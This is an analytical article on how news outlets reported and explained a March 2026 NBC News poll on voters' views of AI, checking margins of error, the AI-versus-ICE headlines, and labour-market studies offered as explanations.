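# How Media Outlets Explained the March 2026 NBC News Poll on AI

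## The poll and what it asked about AI

In March 2026 the American broadcaster NBC News published a national poll in which 26% of registered voters had positive feelings about artificial intelligence (AI) and 46% had negative ones. Pollsters also asked about politicians, political parties, a pope and a foreign country. Of the 14 names in the published ranking, only the Democratic Party and Iran were rated lower than AI. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out the Trump administration's deportations, was rated slightly higher.

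Many who wrote about those numbers also tried to explain them. NBC's pollsters talked about jobs. A technology site brought up electricity bills, layoffs and the bombing of Iran. A conservative columnist argued that the AI industry had earned the public's distrust, and other writers were struck that voters in both parties seemed uneasy. Any of these explanations might be right, but none comes from the voters in the poll, because the published questions didn't include one about the reasons for their views.

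### Who ran the poll and how

Hart Research Associates, a Democratic polling firm, and Public Opinion Strategies, a Republican one, interviewed 1,000 registered voters for NBC between February 27 and March 3, 2026. *NBC News Survey* (Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies, 2026), the questionnaire with the results filled in, lists 620 interviews by cellphone and 309 through an online survey that voters received by text message. The other 71 were presumably landline calls, since NBC's own story on the AI results, *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026), mentions only telephone interviews and the text-message survey.

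The sample is evenly split politically. Democrats and Democratic leaners make up 42% of it, as do Republicans and Republican leaners. In the 2024 election, 45% said they voted for Donald Trump and 44% for Kamala Harris. So AI's poor score can't be due to the sample having too many voters from one party.

The firms give a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points. A margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone could move a result, usually at 95% confidence: if the firms repeated the poll many times with fresh samples, about 19 results in 20 would land within that distance of the true figure for all registered voters. The number comes from the standard formula for a percentage near 50%:

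1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The margin of error formula accounts only for chance. People who hang up on pollsters or ignore their texts may think differently about AI from people who answer, and the formula doesn't account for that difference. It also leaves out the effect of weighting, the adjustment pollsters use to make a sample resemble the population. Weighting usually widens the true margin somewhat.

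The 3.1-point margin of error applies only to the full sample, and results for subgroups are less precise. Voters aged 18 to 34 make up a quarter of the respondents, or roughly 250 people, so the same formula gives a margin of about 6.2 points for them.

### The four questions about AI

Early in the interview, the pollsters presented a list of names in random order and asked voters to rate their feelings toward each on a five-point scale. AI appeared as "AI, that is Artificial Intelligence." The answers were 5% very positive, 21% somewhat positive, 27% neutral, 24% somewhat negative and 22% very negative, with 1% unsure. The 26% positive and 46% negative in the news stories combine the two answers at each end of the scale. These totals obscure how much of the opinion was lukewarm, since 51% of voters chose either "neutral" or "somewhat negative."

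Near the end of the interview, the pollsters returned to AI and asked voters to choose between two statements, rotating their order. Thirty-four percent agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 57% agreed that the risks outweigh the benefits. Another 2% volunteered that it was a little of both, and 7% weren't sure.

In the poll, 57% of voters see more risk than benefit in AI, but only 46% feel negative about it. The question format probably explains part of the gap. The rating scale had a neutral point and the pair of statements didn't, so many people who had given a neutral rating then had to pick a side. At least 11% of voters must have put the risks first without rating AI negatively. That position is coherent, since people can feel neutral about cars and still call them dangerous, but it makes the 57% a poor measure of how many voters dislike AI.

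In a third item, voters said whether Democrats or Republicans would do a better job on each of several issues, or whether both would be about the same. The pollsters invited them to say so if they thought neither would do well. On "dealing with artificial intelligence," 20% picked the Republicans, 19% picked the Democrats, 24% said both were about the same, 33% said neither was good, and 4% weren't sure. The one-point Republican lead is not statistically significant. The next-highest share answering "neither" on any issue in the set was 17%, for healthcare. Bill McInturff of Public Opinion Strategies told Smith that the issue was "up for grabs." That seems a fair reading, though the 33% could equally mean that a third of voters doubt anyone in government can handle AI.

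Finally, the pollsters asked voters whether they had used an AI platform in the past two or three months, giving ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as examples. Fifty-six percent said they had, and 44% said they hadn't.

The question on AI use is the only one of the four with earlier figures beside it. Gizmodo (2026) described use as rising from 48% in December 2025 to 56% in March, but the questionnaire also lists 53% for August 2025, so the figure fell before it rose. A footnote attributes both older figures to CNBC's All-America Economic Survey. The questionnaire labels them as covering all adults, while the March figure covers registered voters. The December dip could be real or noise, but either way it would be risky to base an argument on a sharp rise in AI use over the winter while opinion soured.

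### Net favorability and the ranking

AI's net favorability made the headlines. This is the percentage of respondents with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative view, which for AI is 26 minus 46, or -20. The table gives the same calculation for every name in the published ranking.

| Name | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Net favorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | 42 | 8 | +34 |
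| Stephen Colbert, television host | 35 | 25 | +10 |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | 34 | 41 | -7 |
| Sanctuary cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement | 33 | 43 | -10 |
| JD Vance, vice president | 38 | 49 | -11 |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democratic congresswoman | 31 | 42 | -11 |
| Donald Trump, president | 41 | 53 | -12 |
| The Republican Party | 37 | 51 | -14 |
| Kamala Harris, former vice president | 34 | 51 | -17 |
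| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | 27 | 45 | -18 |
| ICE | 38 | 56 | -18 |
| AI | 26 | 46 | -20 |
| The Democratic Party | 30 | 52 | -22 |
| Iran | 8 | 61 | -53 |

Net favorability combines the positive and negative shares into one number, which makes ranking easy but loses information. A score of -20 could mean that 40% of people like something and 60% dislike it, or that 5% like it, 25% dislike it and the rest are neutral. AI falls between those cases, with 27% neutral. The measure also gives "somewhat negative" and "very negative" answers the same weight.

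A net score is less precise than the percentages that go into it, too. If *p* is the positive share, *q* the negative share and *N* the number of people, its margin of error is

1.96 × √( [*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²] / *N* )

For AI, with *p* = 0.26, *q* = 0.46 and *N* = 1,000, this comes to about 5.1 points, so a reasonable range for AI's true net favorability is roughly -25 to -15. The whole range is below zero, which is solid evidence that AI's net favorability is negative. AI's exact rank is much less certain, because the two-point gaps between it and ICE above and the Democratic Party below are smaller than the uncertainty in AI's own score.

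Not everyone rated every name. Only half the sample rated Colbert. The pollsters added Iran on February 28, a day into the interviewing, so 753 people rated it.

The pollsters also tested names beyond the 14 in the table. On March 16, NBC released further results from the same interviews. *Poll: Israel's standing plummets among Democrats, fueling primaries on the left* (Kamisar, 2026) reported ratings of Israel and the Palestinian territories that are missing from the questionnaire published earlier. The Jerusalem Post gave Israel's overall ratings as 32% positive and 39% negative. Israel's net rating of -7 is level with Rubio's and does not change AI's position near the bottom. Kamisar gave no overall figure for the Palestinian territories, so AI can be called third from last only among the 14 names in the table.

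### A first reading with nothing to compare it to

The questionnaire includes past ratings for several of the names, going back to July 1990 for Trump and April 2018 for ICE. For AI, it lists ratings only from March 2026. The risks-and-benefits question and the question about the parties also have only one set of results each. When Public Opinion Strategies announced the poll, it listed artificial intelligence among its "new data."

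A single reading can't show a change, since the March figures would look the same whether AI had scored -5 or -35 a year earlier. But some of the coverage treated the poll as proof of a trend. In *People Really, Really Despise AI*, an article on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann first claimed that hostility to AI had "surged over the last year" and then cited the NBC numbers to show how large the backlash was.

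The claim may well be true. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on March 30, three weeks after Tangermann's article, found that a growing number of Americans think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the share as 55%, up 11 points since April 2025. Quinnipiac could measure the change because it had asked the question before. Its question is about expected harm, while NBC's is about feelings, but it is much better evidence of souring opinion than anything in the NBC poll.

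NBC polled on AI again in September. KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reported that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. The difference between that 70% and the 46% from March doesn't establish that opinion of AI collapsed, because the later survey, by the NBC News Decision Desk, covered all adults and asked them to weigh worry against excitement. Someone can be more worried than excited and still rate AI as neutral. Identifying a trend would require repeating the March question.

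### No question about reasons

Pollsters typically learn the reasons for people's opinions by asking them to explain in their own words or to choose from a list of possible concerns. Both methods record what people say worries them, which may not be what caused their opinion. Someone who came to dislike AI after a bad week with a customer service bot may still answer "jobs" because that concern is widely discussed. Even so, these answers would provide some evidence of why people hold their views.

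The published NBC questionnaire contains neither kind of question about AI. It also has no questions about electricity bills, layoffs caused by AI, the military's use of AI or trust in AI companies, which writers later named as causes. Voters chose the most important issue facing the country from a list that did not include AI, so the poll does not show how much AI worries people compared with, say, inflation.

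The poll does include data on who dislikes AI. The pollsters could split the answers by age, sex, party and occupation, and they found large differences, which they linked to fears about work. Such differences can make one explanation for the dislike more plausible than another, but they rarely rule out all the others. If young voters are more negative than older ones, for example, they may be worried about entry-level jobs, but they may also see more AI-generated junk online or be further to the left.

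This account may be incomplete because the firms withheld one question. The questionnaire lists Q27 only as "held for future release." If it asked about reasons for disliking AI, the outlets would have been guessing at something NBC already knew.

Q27 almost certainly wasn't about AI. It follows a question about voting rules, and the pollsters introduce AI as a new subject only at Q28. The results that Kamisar reported on March 16 also include a question missing from the earlier document, which asked whether voters sympathize more with Israelis (40%) or Palestinians (39%). That question is the obvious candidate for Q27, although this is an inference. The published numbering runs from Q4 to Q29 without a gap, which leaves little room for another hidden question.

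### The outlets that supplied the reasons

Fortune (2026) reported the results on March 9, a day before NBC published its own story about AI, Smith's article, which included the pollsters' comments about jobs. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) repeated NBC's main numbers on March 10. Four other outlets are relevant for the explanations they offered or the pattern they stressed.

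Futurism is a technology news site that the digital publisher Recurrent Ventures bought in the early 2020s. It has no party affiliation, but its article, by Tangermann, is hostile in tone toward the AI industry. The article is undated but refers to the AI company Anthropic suing the Pentagon "today," which puts it at about March 9. If so, it probably appeared before the pollsters' remarks about jobs, and the causes it lists are Futurism's own.

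The Blaze is a conservative outlet founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck and now part of Blaze Media. It ran an opinion column by Donald Kendal, which was online by March 14. Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website, belongs to a publicly traded company run by its founder, Christopher Ruddy. YourTango is a lifestyle site founded by Andrea Miller that mostly covers relationships and psychology and has no obvious political leaning. It covered the poll late, on March 31, in Laura Lomas's *Survey Reveals The One Thing Most Americans Actually Agree Is The Absolute Worst* (2026).

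The four outlets only loosely represent the political spectrum. Two are conservative, two don't mainly cover politics, and none is a left-wing political outlet. If all four had named the same cause, that would have been weaker evidence of agreement between left and right than it sounds.

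## Headlines that said AI is hated more than ICE

Several outlets focused on AI's place near the bottom of the ranking, and the comparison with ICE caught on. Gizmodo ran the headline *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*, and Gadget Review ran *Polling Reveals That Americans Hate AI More Than ICE*. Futurism made the same comparison in the text of its article.

The comparison with ICE was striking because ICE was unpopular. Loffman (2026), writing for PBS News in early February, reported on a poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans said the agency had gone too far. NBC's pollsters, Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies, had found ICE at 39% positive and 50% negative in October 2025, a net score of -11. By March its net score was -18. If ICE had kept its October score, AI would have trailed it by nine points instead of two. ICE's decline made the comparison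 more shocking but also much less secure, because it left such a small gap between the two scores.

Other outlets wrote different headlines from the same table. Fortune's *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) led with the two names below AI and mentioned ICE later. CNET's headline, preserved on the news aggregator Ground News as *AI Is One of the Least-Liked Things in America* (2026), avoided the word "hate." The Washington Times (2026) report of March 12 opened with the question about risks and benefits and mentioned ICE only in a list of the names in the poll.

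Political writers made little use of the AI result. The Washington Examiner's *ICE is more popular than Democrats, NBC poll shows* (2026) treated ICE's net score of -18 as good news for the agency because the Democratic Party had -22. Mediaite's *Wild New Poll Finds That Trump Is More Popular Than Newsom* made a similar comparison. Outlets therefore used ICE's score as evidence both that AI was unpopular and that ICE was doing well against the Democrats. But 50% of the same voters wanted Democrats to control Congress and 44% wanted Republicans to, so a party with a bad net score can still have a lot of practical support.

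### Is the two-point gap real?

To find out whether the two points between AI and ICE mean anything, we need the margin of error on the gap itself.

The formula for a single net score gave about 5.1 points for AI. For ICE, with 38% positive and 56% negative, it gives

1.96 × √( [0.38 + 0.56 − (0.38 − 0.56)²] / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 points. If the two scores came from separate groups of people, the margin on the difference between them would be

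√(5.1² + 5.9²) ≈ 7.8 points

A gap of two points is nowhere near that.

However, the scores didn't come from separate groups. The same 1,000 people rated both names, and this can shrink the margin. Suppose that everyone who disliked ICE also disliked AI, and everyone who liked one liked the other. An unlucky sample with too many grumpy people would then drag both scores down together, and the gap between them would hardly move. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of answers, the margin on the gap becomes

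√(5.1² + 5.9² − 2 × *r* × 5.1 × 5.9)

For this to fall below two points, *r* has to be above about 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

The published totals don't allow a correlation that high. The closest possible match has 46% of voters negative about both names, 26% positive about both and 6% neutral about both. The other 22% have an opinion about ICE but none about AI, because ICE drew more positive and more negative answers than AI did. In this case, the correlation is about 0.87 and the margin of error on the gap is 2.9 points. So, taking the published percentages at face value, no pattern of answers could have made the two-point gap statistically significant. The real correlation is presumably much lower, since a person's view of deportations isn't a good predictor of their view of chatbots, and the real margin is probably closer to 7.8 points.

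Accounting for weighting and rounding would not make the headline better supported. These calculations ignore weighting, which would usually make the margins wider. The pollsters also rounded every percentage to a whole number, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to four points.

The same test casts doubt on most of the other rankings in the coverage. AI's score is too close to those of ICE, Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and both political parties to rank it above or below them, so Fortune's claim that people dislike AI less than they dislike Democrats has the same problem as Gizmodo's claim about ICE. The eight-point gap between AI and Donald Trump is borderline. Of the headlines' comparisons, only the one with Iran, which scored 33 points below AI, is beyond doubt.

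### Is "hate" the right word?

Even if the ranking were exact, it wouldn't show that more people hate AI than hate ICE. The full answers look very different:

| Rating | AI (%) | ICE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 5 | 26 |
| Somewhat positive | 21 | 12 |
| Neutral | 27 | 6 |
| Somewhat negative | 24 | 9 |
| Very negative | 22 | 47 |

More voters feel negative about ICE than about AI, by 56% to 46%, and more than twice as many feel *very* negative about ICE as about AI. AI has the lower net score because its positive share is 12 points lower than ICE's, while its negative share is only 10 points lower.

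If "hate" means a very negative rating, AI is the twelfth most hated of the 14 names. Only Stephen Colbert and the pope have smaller shares of very negative ratings, and ICE and Trump are tied for the largest.

The order of AI and ICE depends on net favorability counting "somewhat" and "very" answers equally. If "very" answers count double, so that each voter's rating runs from +2 to -2, AI averages -0.37 and ICE averages -0.39. That makes ICE the less popular of the two, though the gap is as flimsy as the original one, and moves AI from third-worst to sixth-worst. Neither weighting is inherently correct.

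The strongest support for these headlines comes from counting only voters who gave a positive or negative rating. Among those voters, 36% were positive about AI and 40% about ICE. By this measure, AI also ranks just below the Democratic Party. Whether the measure is fair depends on what the 27% who called themselves neutral about AI really think.

The evidence on which way neutral voters lean is mixed. The answers to NBC's question about risks and benefits suggest that many lean against AI, but a later survey suggests the opposite. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reported that 46% of Americans were favorable towards AI and 45% unfavorable in early October, with only 9% giving neither answer. The unfavorable share is about what NBC found in March, while the favorable share is 20 points higher. We'd expect this if most neutral people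 lean positive when they have to pick a side. But the comparison is rough, because the two polls were seven months apart and Navigator Research found 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable only a month before its October poll. Opinion may be changing, or the measurements may be noisy.

CNET's "least-liked" is more accurate than "hated," because only Iran had a smaller positive share than AI's 26%, as The Washington Times correctly noted. CNET's one-line summary on Ground News is slightly inaccurate in stating that people view AI "more positively" than the Democratic Party. AI had the better net score, but a larger share of voters, 30%, had a positive view of the party.

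### The reasons the articles offered

Most of these articles went straight from the numbers to a list of complaints about AI. In Fortune, Angelo put much of the list under the subheading "A powerful technology with bad PR." The phrase suggests that the industry has explained a good product badly, but the examples beneath it don't really fit that. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and California nurses struck a year later over "untested" AI in hospitals. Angelo also mentions a report by the AI company Anthropic finding that AI could in theory do most tasks in business, finance, coding and law. People worried about being replaced object to what the technology may do, and better publicity wouldn't obviously help. If anything, Anthropic's report is an example of the industry's own publicity causing that worry.

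Angelo cited one outside poll. The research firm Verasight found in February that 56% of Americans were anxious about AI's rise, which it attributed to unresolved concerns about trustworthiness, privacy and social responsibility. Anxiety is close to the emotion in question, but Verasight's finding doesn't establish that the same concerns lowered AI's rating in NBC's poll.

Gizmodo gave the longest list of reasons: white-collar unemployment, chatbot addiction, lawsuits by grieving families, surveillance, war, and the water and electricity that data centers use. It also called AI "incredibly underregulated" and said that large technology companies are spending heavily on friendly candidates to keep it that way, while their critics campaign on the issue.

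Weak regulation is a plausible grievance. The high share of "neither" answers to the question about the parties could mean that people felt nobody was in charge, or that they hadn't heard either party talk about AI much. The case for campaign money is weaker, since the poll has no question about it and Gizmodo gave no sign of how many voters know about the spending. Some of the other items rest on real evidence of anger, such as Gizmodo's report that cancellations of data center projects quadrupled in 2025 because of local resistance. But a determined group of neighbors can stop a project without any change in national opinion.

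In its news report, The Washington Times attributed the result to fear of job losses and, unusually, gave evidence against that fear as well as for it. It cited the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which counted about 12,700 jobs lost to AI and 119,900 created through AI data centers. It also cited a survey by the workforce firm Careerminds, in which roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs later rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut. These figures help in judging whether the fear is justified, but not whether it explains the poll, because people can dislike AI over job losses that never happen.

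Four days later the paper ran a column in which Kelly Sadler, commentary editor of The Washington Times, gave a quite different explanation. Sadler argued that voters are skeptical of AI because they have "lived through the internet revolution." In Sadler's view, the internet delivered the growth its promoters promised, but social media then brought depression and anxiety among the young, which nobody had warned them about. People hearing similar promises about AI therefore now ask what the catch is. Sadler cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots had encouraged suicide, and concluded that the NBC poll showed Americans were "smart enough" to see the downsides coming.

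The poll can't show that, but the idea does lead to a prediction. If living through the internet's rise made people wary, those who remember life before it should be among the most skeptical. The paper's own news report put men over 50 at +2, far above the national figure, and young adults far below it. Sadler could reply that young people suffered most from social media and so learned the lesson best. That's possible, but it is a different argument from one about remembering old promises.

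### Using AI and disliking it

Several writers also saw a contradiction between AI's poor ratings and the fact that 56% of voters had used it recently. Gizmodo called it "cognitive dissonance," and YourTango quoted CNET's Macy Meyer, who saw a "striking disconnect." Gadget Review compared AI to a toxic ex whom people keep texting at 2 AM.

The number of voters who both use AI and dislike it can't be calculated from the totals. Since 56% used AI and 46% disliked it, at least 2% of voters must have done both. At least 13% must have used AI and put the risks first. The true figures are probably well above these minimums. Someone who uses a chatbot because their employer expects it, or who finds it handy but worries about its effect on schools, isn't contradicting themselves.

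### Mistakes that spread

Gizmodo compared AI with Trump by giving the president's "current net approval rating" as -19. That number isn't from the NBC poll, which had Trump at -10 on job approval (44% approving, 54% disapproving) and -12 on the positive-to-negative scale used for AI. It may have come from another pollster. YouGov (2026), for instance, had Trump's net approval at -18 in late February. Mixing polls weakened Gizmodo's case by making AI and Trump look almost tied, when AI was eight points behind Trump in NBC's own ranking.

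The article also said that a majority of voters thought neither party was dealing adequately with AI, but the actual figure was 33%. The mistake probably came from adding the 24% who said the parties were about the same, which brings the total to 57%. But someone who thinks both parties would handle AI well could also answer "about the same." The Washington Times made a similar claim in its opening sentence, then gave the correct percentages further down.

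At least one trade site repeated both the -19 figure and the false claim of a majority. It also listed much the same harms that Gizmodo had offered as possible reasons for AI's unpopularity, in nearly the same order, but said that voters had cited them. The poll's respondents had no chance to give reasons.

Particle's *NBC Poll*, a summary on a news app, also misdated the earlier figure for AI use. It dated the 48% to late 2024, but the questionnaire lists it under December 2025, so a three-month rise appeared to have taken more than a year. Gadget Review had the date right but wrote that "hatred deepened" as use grew, although the pollsters had no earlier rating of AI for comparison.

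The Washington Times reported that voters thought the "costs" of AI outweighed the benefits, but the question was about risks. A cost can be something people already pay, such as a higher electricity bill, while a risk may never materialize. The paper also gave net ratings of -44 for men aged 18 to 34 and -41 for women of the same age. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* lists -44 for everyone aged 18 to 34 and -41 for women aged 18 to 49. If those labels are right, the newspaper gave readers the impression that young men dislike AI slightly more than young women do, which the numbers don't show.

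## NBC News and its pollsters on jobs

NBC's explanation came from Micah Roberts, a pollster at Public Opinion Strategies who helped run the poll. He told Allan Smith that the results reflected "a lot of concerns that people have about this technology negatively impacting jobs." Roberts thought these concerns were especially relevant to younger voters and women under 50. He also saw a divide by education and economic circumstances, with dislike of AI falling as education rises.

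Alongside these remarks, Smith noted that the job market had shrunk in five of the previous nine months and that a record 25% of unemployed workers in November had four-year degrees. The record is less alarming than it sounds, because graduates' share of the unemployed tends to grow as more workers get degrees, even if graduates are no more likely to lose their jobs. In NBC's own sample, 38% of voters had at least a bachelor's degree, which suggests that graduates are still underrepresented among the unemployed.

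The article also mentioned electricity bills, child safety and military AI, but only as issues that politicians were taking up. Jobs were the only cause that a pollster connected to the ratings.

### The groups Roberts pointed to

Smith reported net favorability for the most negative and most positive groups. NBC didn't publish the group sizes, but the age, sex and class breakdowns in the questionnaire from Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies allow a rough estimate. The margins below assume that each group had the same share of neutral voters as the full sample.

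| Group | Net favorability of AI | Approximate number of voters | Approximate margin of error on the net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 34 | -44 | 250 | ±9 |
| Women aged 18 to 49 | -41 | 245 | ±9 |
| Men over 50 | +2 | 250 | ±11 |
| Upper-class voters | +2 | 190 | ±12 |

NBC's "upper class" group presumably combines the 16% of voters who called themselves upper middle class with the 3% who said they were well-to-do, since "upper class" wasn't an answer voters could choose.

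The true value of either +2 score could be somewhat below zero. But the 46-point gap between young voters and men over 50 is far larger than its margin of error of about 14 points, so Roberts was right that these groups differ. The scores for young voters and women under 50 are partly based on the same people, because about half of those women are also under 35.

Young voters lowered AI's overall score, but older voters also viewed AI negatively on balance. If voters under 35 made up a quarter of the sample and averaged -44, and the whole sample averaged -20, then voters aged 35 and over must have averaged about -12.

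Roberts also saw "a work component" in who uses AI. Among professionals and managers, 77% had used it recently, compared with 74% of white-collar workers, 50% of blue-collar workers and 30% of retirees. These figures suggest that many people encounter AI through office work. They don't show whether office workers fear it, and Smith's article doesn't give ratings of AI by occupation.

Those ratings would be a much better test, because retirees made up 27% of the sample and have no job to lose. If they disliked AI as much as working people of a similar age, fear for one's own job would look like a weak explanation. Roberts may have seen this comparison, but NBC didn't publish it.

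The published explanation is an inference from which groups dislike AI, so there could be other causes. But it's possible to check whether the groups that dislike AI most have more to lose in the job market.

### The Stanford payroll study

Smith cited a 16% relative decline in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the "industries" most exposed to generative AI. The number comes from the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study that compares occupations rather than industries. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, so a programmer at a hospital is highly exposed but an orderly there isn't.

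*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as the rest, there would be 110 young workers in them for every 100 in 2022, but there were only 89:

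1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

This is the 19% in the new version's headline finding. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. The figure comes from a simple comparison, which put the shortfall at 15% in July 2025, so the shortfall grew by four points in 11 months. The earlier figure of 16% isn't comparable because the researchers then used a statistical model designed to filter out shocks to individual firms.

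In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the revision, the researchers also acknowledge that the model behind the older figure was sensitive to changes in how they processed the data. The 16% that NBC cited is therefore less certain than it looked in March.

Some details fit Roberts's explanation well. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, which could help explain why older men were relaxed about AI. The gap for young workers came from slower hiring, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid.

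The age groups match less well. NBC's young voters were 18 to 34, and about two-thirds of them were 25 or older. In their main sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 26 to 30 or 31 to 34. Much of NBC's most hostile age group was therefore too old to belong to the group with the clearest job losses, though they could still worry about being next.

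### Is AI the cause?

Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google who criticized the study blamed interest rates instead, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these ideas by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Without adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, and adjusting for remote work reduced the gap to 15 points. The gap also remained when they excluded technology firms.

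Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made more difference. It halved the gap to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. This is hard to interpret. Graduates may have been having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect.

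Timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. By November 2022, they were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. They kept falling for more than three years after that, which a simple return to normal wouldn't explain.

A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources closely matched for professional, information and financial services, and the Census Bureau's changes to its population weights may explain some of the difference elsewhere. There is decent evidence of a shortfall in some office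 jobs, but 19% would be a risky estimate for the whole country.

Other researchers have found less damage. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with previous summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

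These findings can be compatible with the Stanford ones. Someone who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to school, which reduces the number of young programmers without adding to unemployment. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. A graduate who took one of those jobs might well resent AI while counting as employed.

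The Stanford result also has some support. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, has pointed to other studies that found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Anthropic is not a typical employer, though. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

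Young people looking for office jobs had some reason to worry in March 2026. That makes Roberts's explanation more believable for them, but it doesn't show that many of the young voters polled were thinking about jobs when they rated AI.

### The people most exposed to AI dislike it least

The other research NBC cited creates a problem for the explanation. Smith wrote that, according to Anthropic, women and older, more educated and higher-paid employees in the most exposed professions were at higher risk of losing their jobs. The source is *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which Anthropic published on March 5, two days after the pollsters finished interviewing.

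Anthropic's researchers measured how much of each job consists of tasks that AI can do and that people already use Claude for at work. They gave full weight to automated tasks and half weight to tasks where AI only assists. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75% of their tasks, while cooks and lifeguards had no measured coverage.

The researchers then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure, using data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The exposed workers were also older and more likely to be women.

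This describes who works in exposed jobs, not who is losing them. Smith's wording is understandable, since the researchers call exposure a measure of "displacement risk." But they found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. They found a 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations, though this was barely statistically significant.

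In the poll, the age, education and income groups more exposed to AI tended to dislike it less. The opposite should be true if people disliked AI because it threatened their own jobs and exposure measured that threat.

| Trait | More exposed to AI, according to Anthropic | More negative about AI, according to NBC |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older workers | Younger voters |
| Education | More educated workers | Less educated voters |
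| Income or class | Higher-paid workers | Voters outside the upper class |
| Sex | Women | Women under 50, compared with men over 50 |

This doesn't rule out the jobs explanation. Many men over 50 are retired, so a study of workers doesn't describe them. Exposure to AI can also help some workers. A senior lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts may get more done, while the junior lawyer who would have written those drafts doesn't get hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this. Employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mainly use AI as an aid.

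But exposure is a weak test if it can mean either danger or opportunity. If the poll had found that highly paid managers disliked AI most, the Anthropic report would have seemed to explain that even better.

Women are the only group in the table whose dislike of AI seems to match their exposure to it, and even for them there is little evidence that AI has eliminated jobs. In *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 44% of women in the data worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. In those jobs, employment of women aged 22 to 25 shrank by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for men. But young women's employment also grew more slowly than young men's in the least exposed jobs, at 1.3% compared with 2.7%. The researchers concluded that the gap between the sexes had no noticeable correlation with AI exposure.

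The Pew Research Center later found a gender gap in job growth that did widen with AI exposure. According to Nicole Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, men's employment grew by an estimated 17.8% in highly exposed occupations between 2017–19 and 2023–26, while women's grew by 0.5%. Women's employment was about as flat in occupations with no exposure, so the gap widened because men's employment grew faster in exposed ones.

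### Party, sex and class

Party affiliation can't account for most of the difference in views of AI between women under 50 and other respondents. Young women lean Democratic, and AI's net score was -36 among Democrats but zero among Republicans. But even if every woman under 50 were a Democrat with typical Democratic views, the group's score would be -36, still above its actual -41. With a more realistic mix of 60% Democrats, 30% Republicans and 10% independents, the score based on party alone would be about -24.

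Another possibility is that women's views of AI have little to do with work. Women have long expressed more worry than men about some other technologies, such as nuclear power. In April 2026, Fox News found that 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 54% of all voters.

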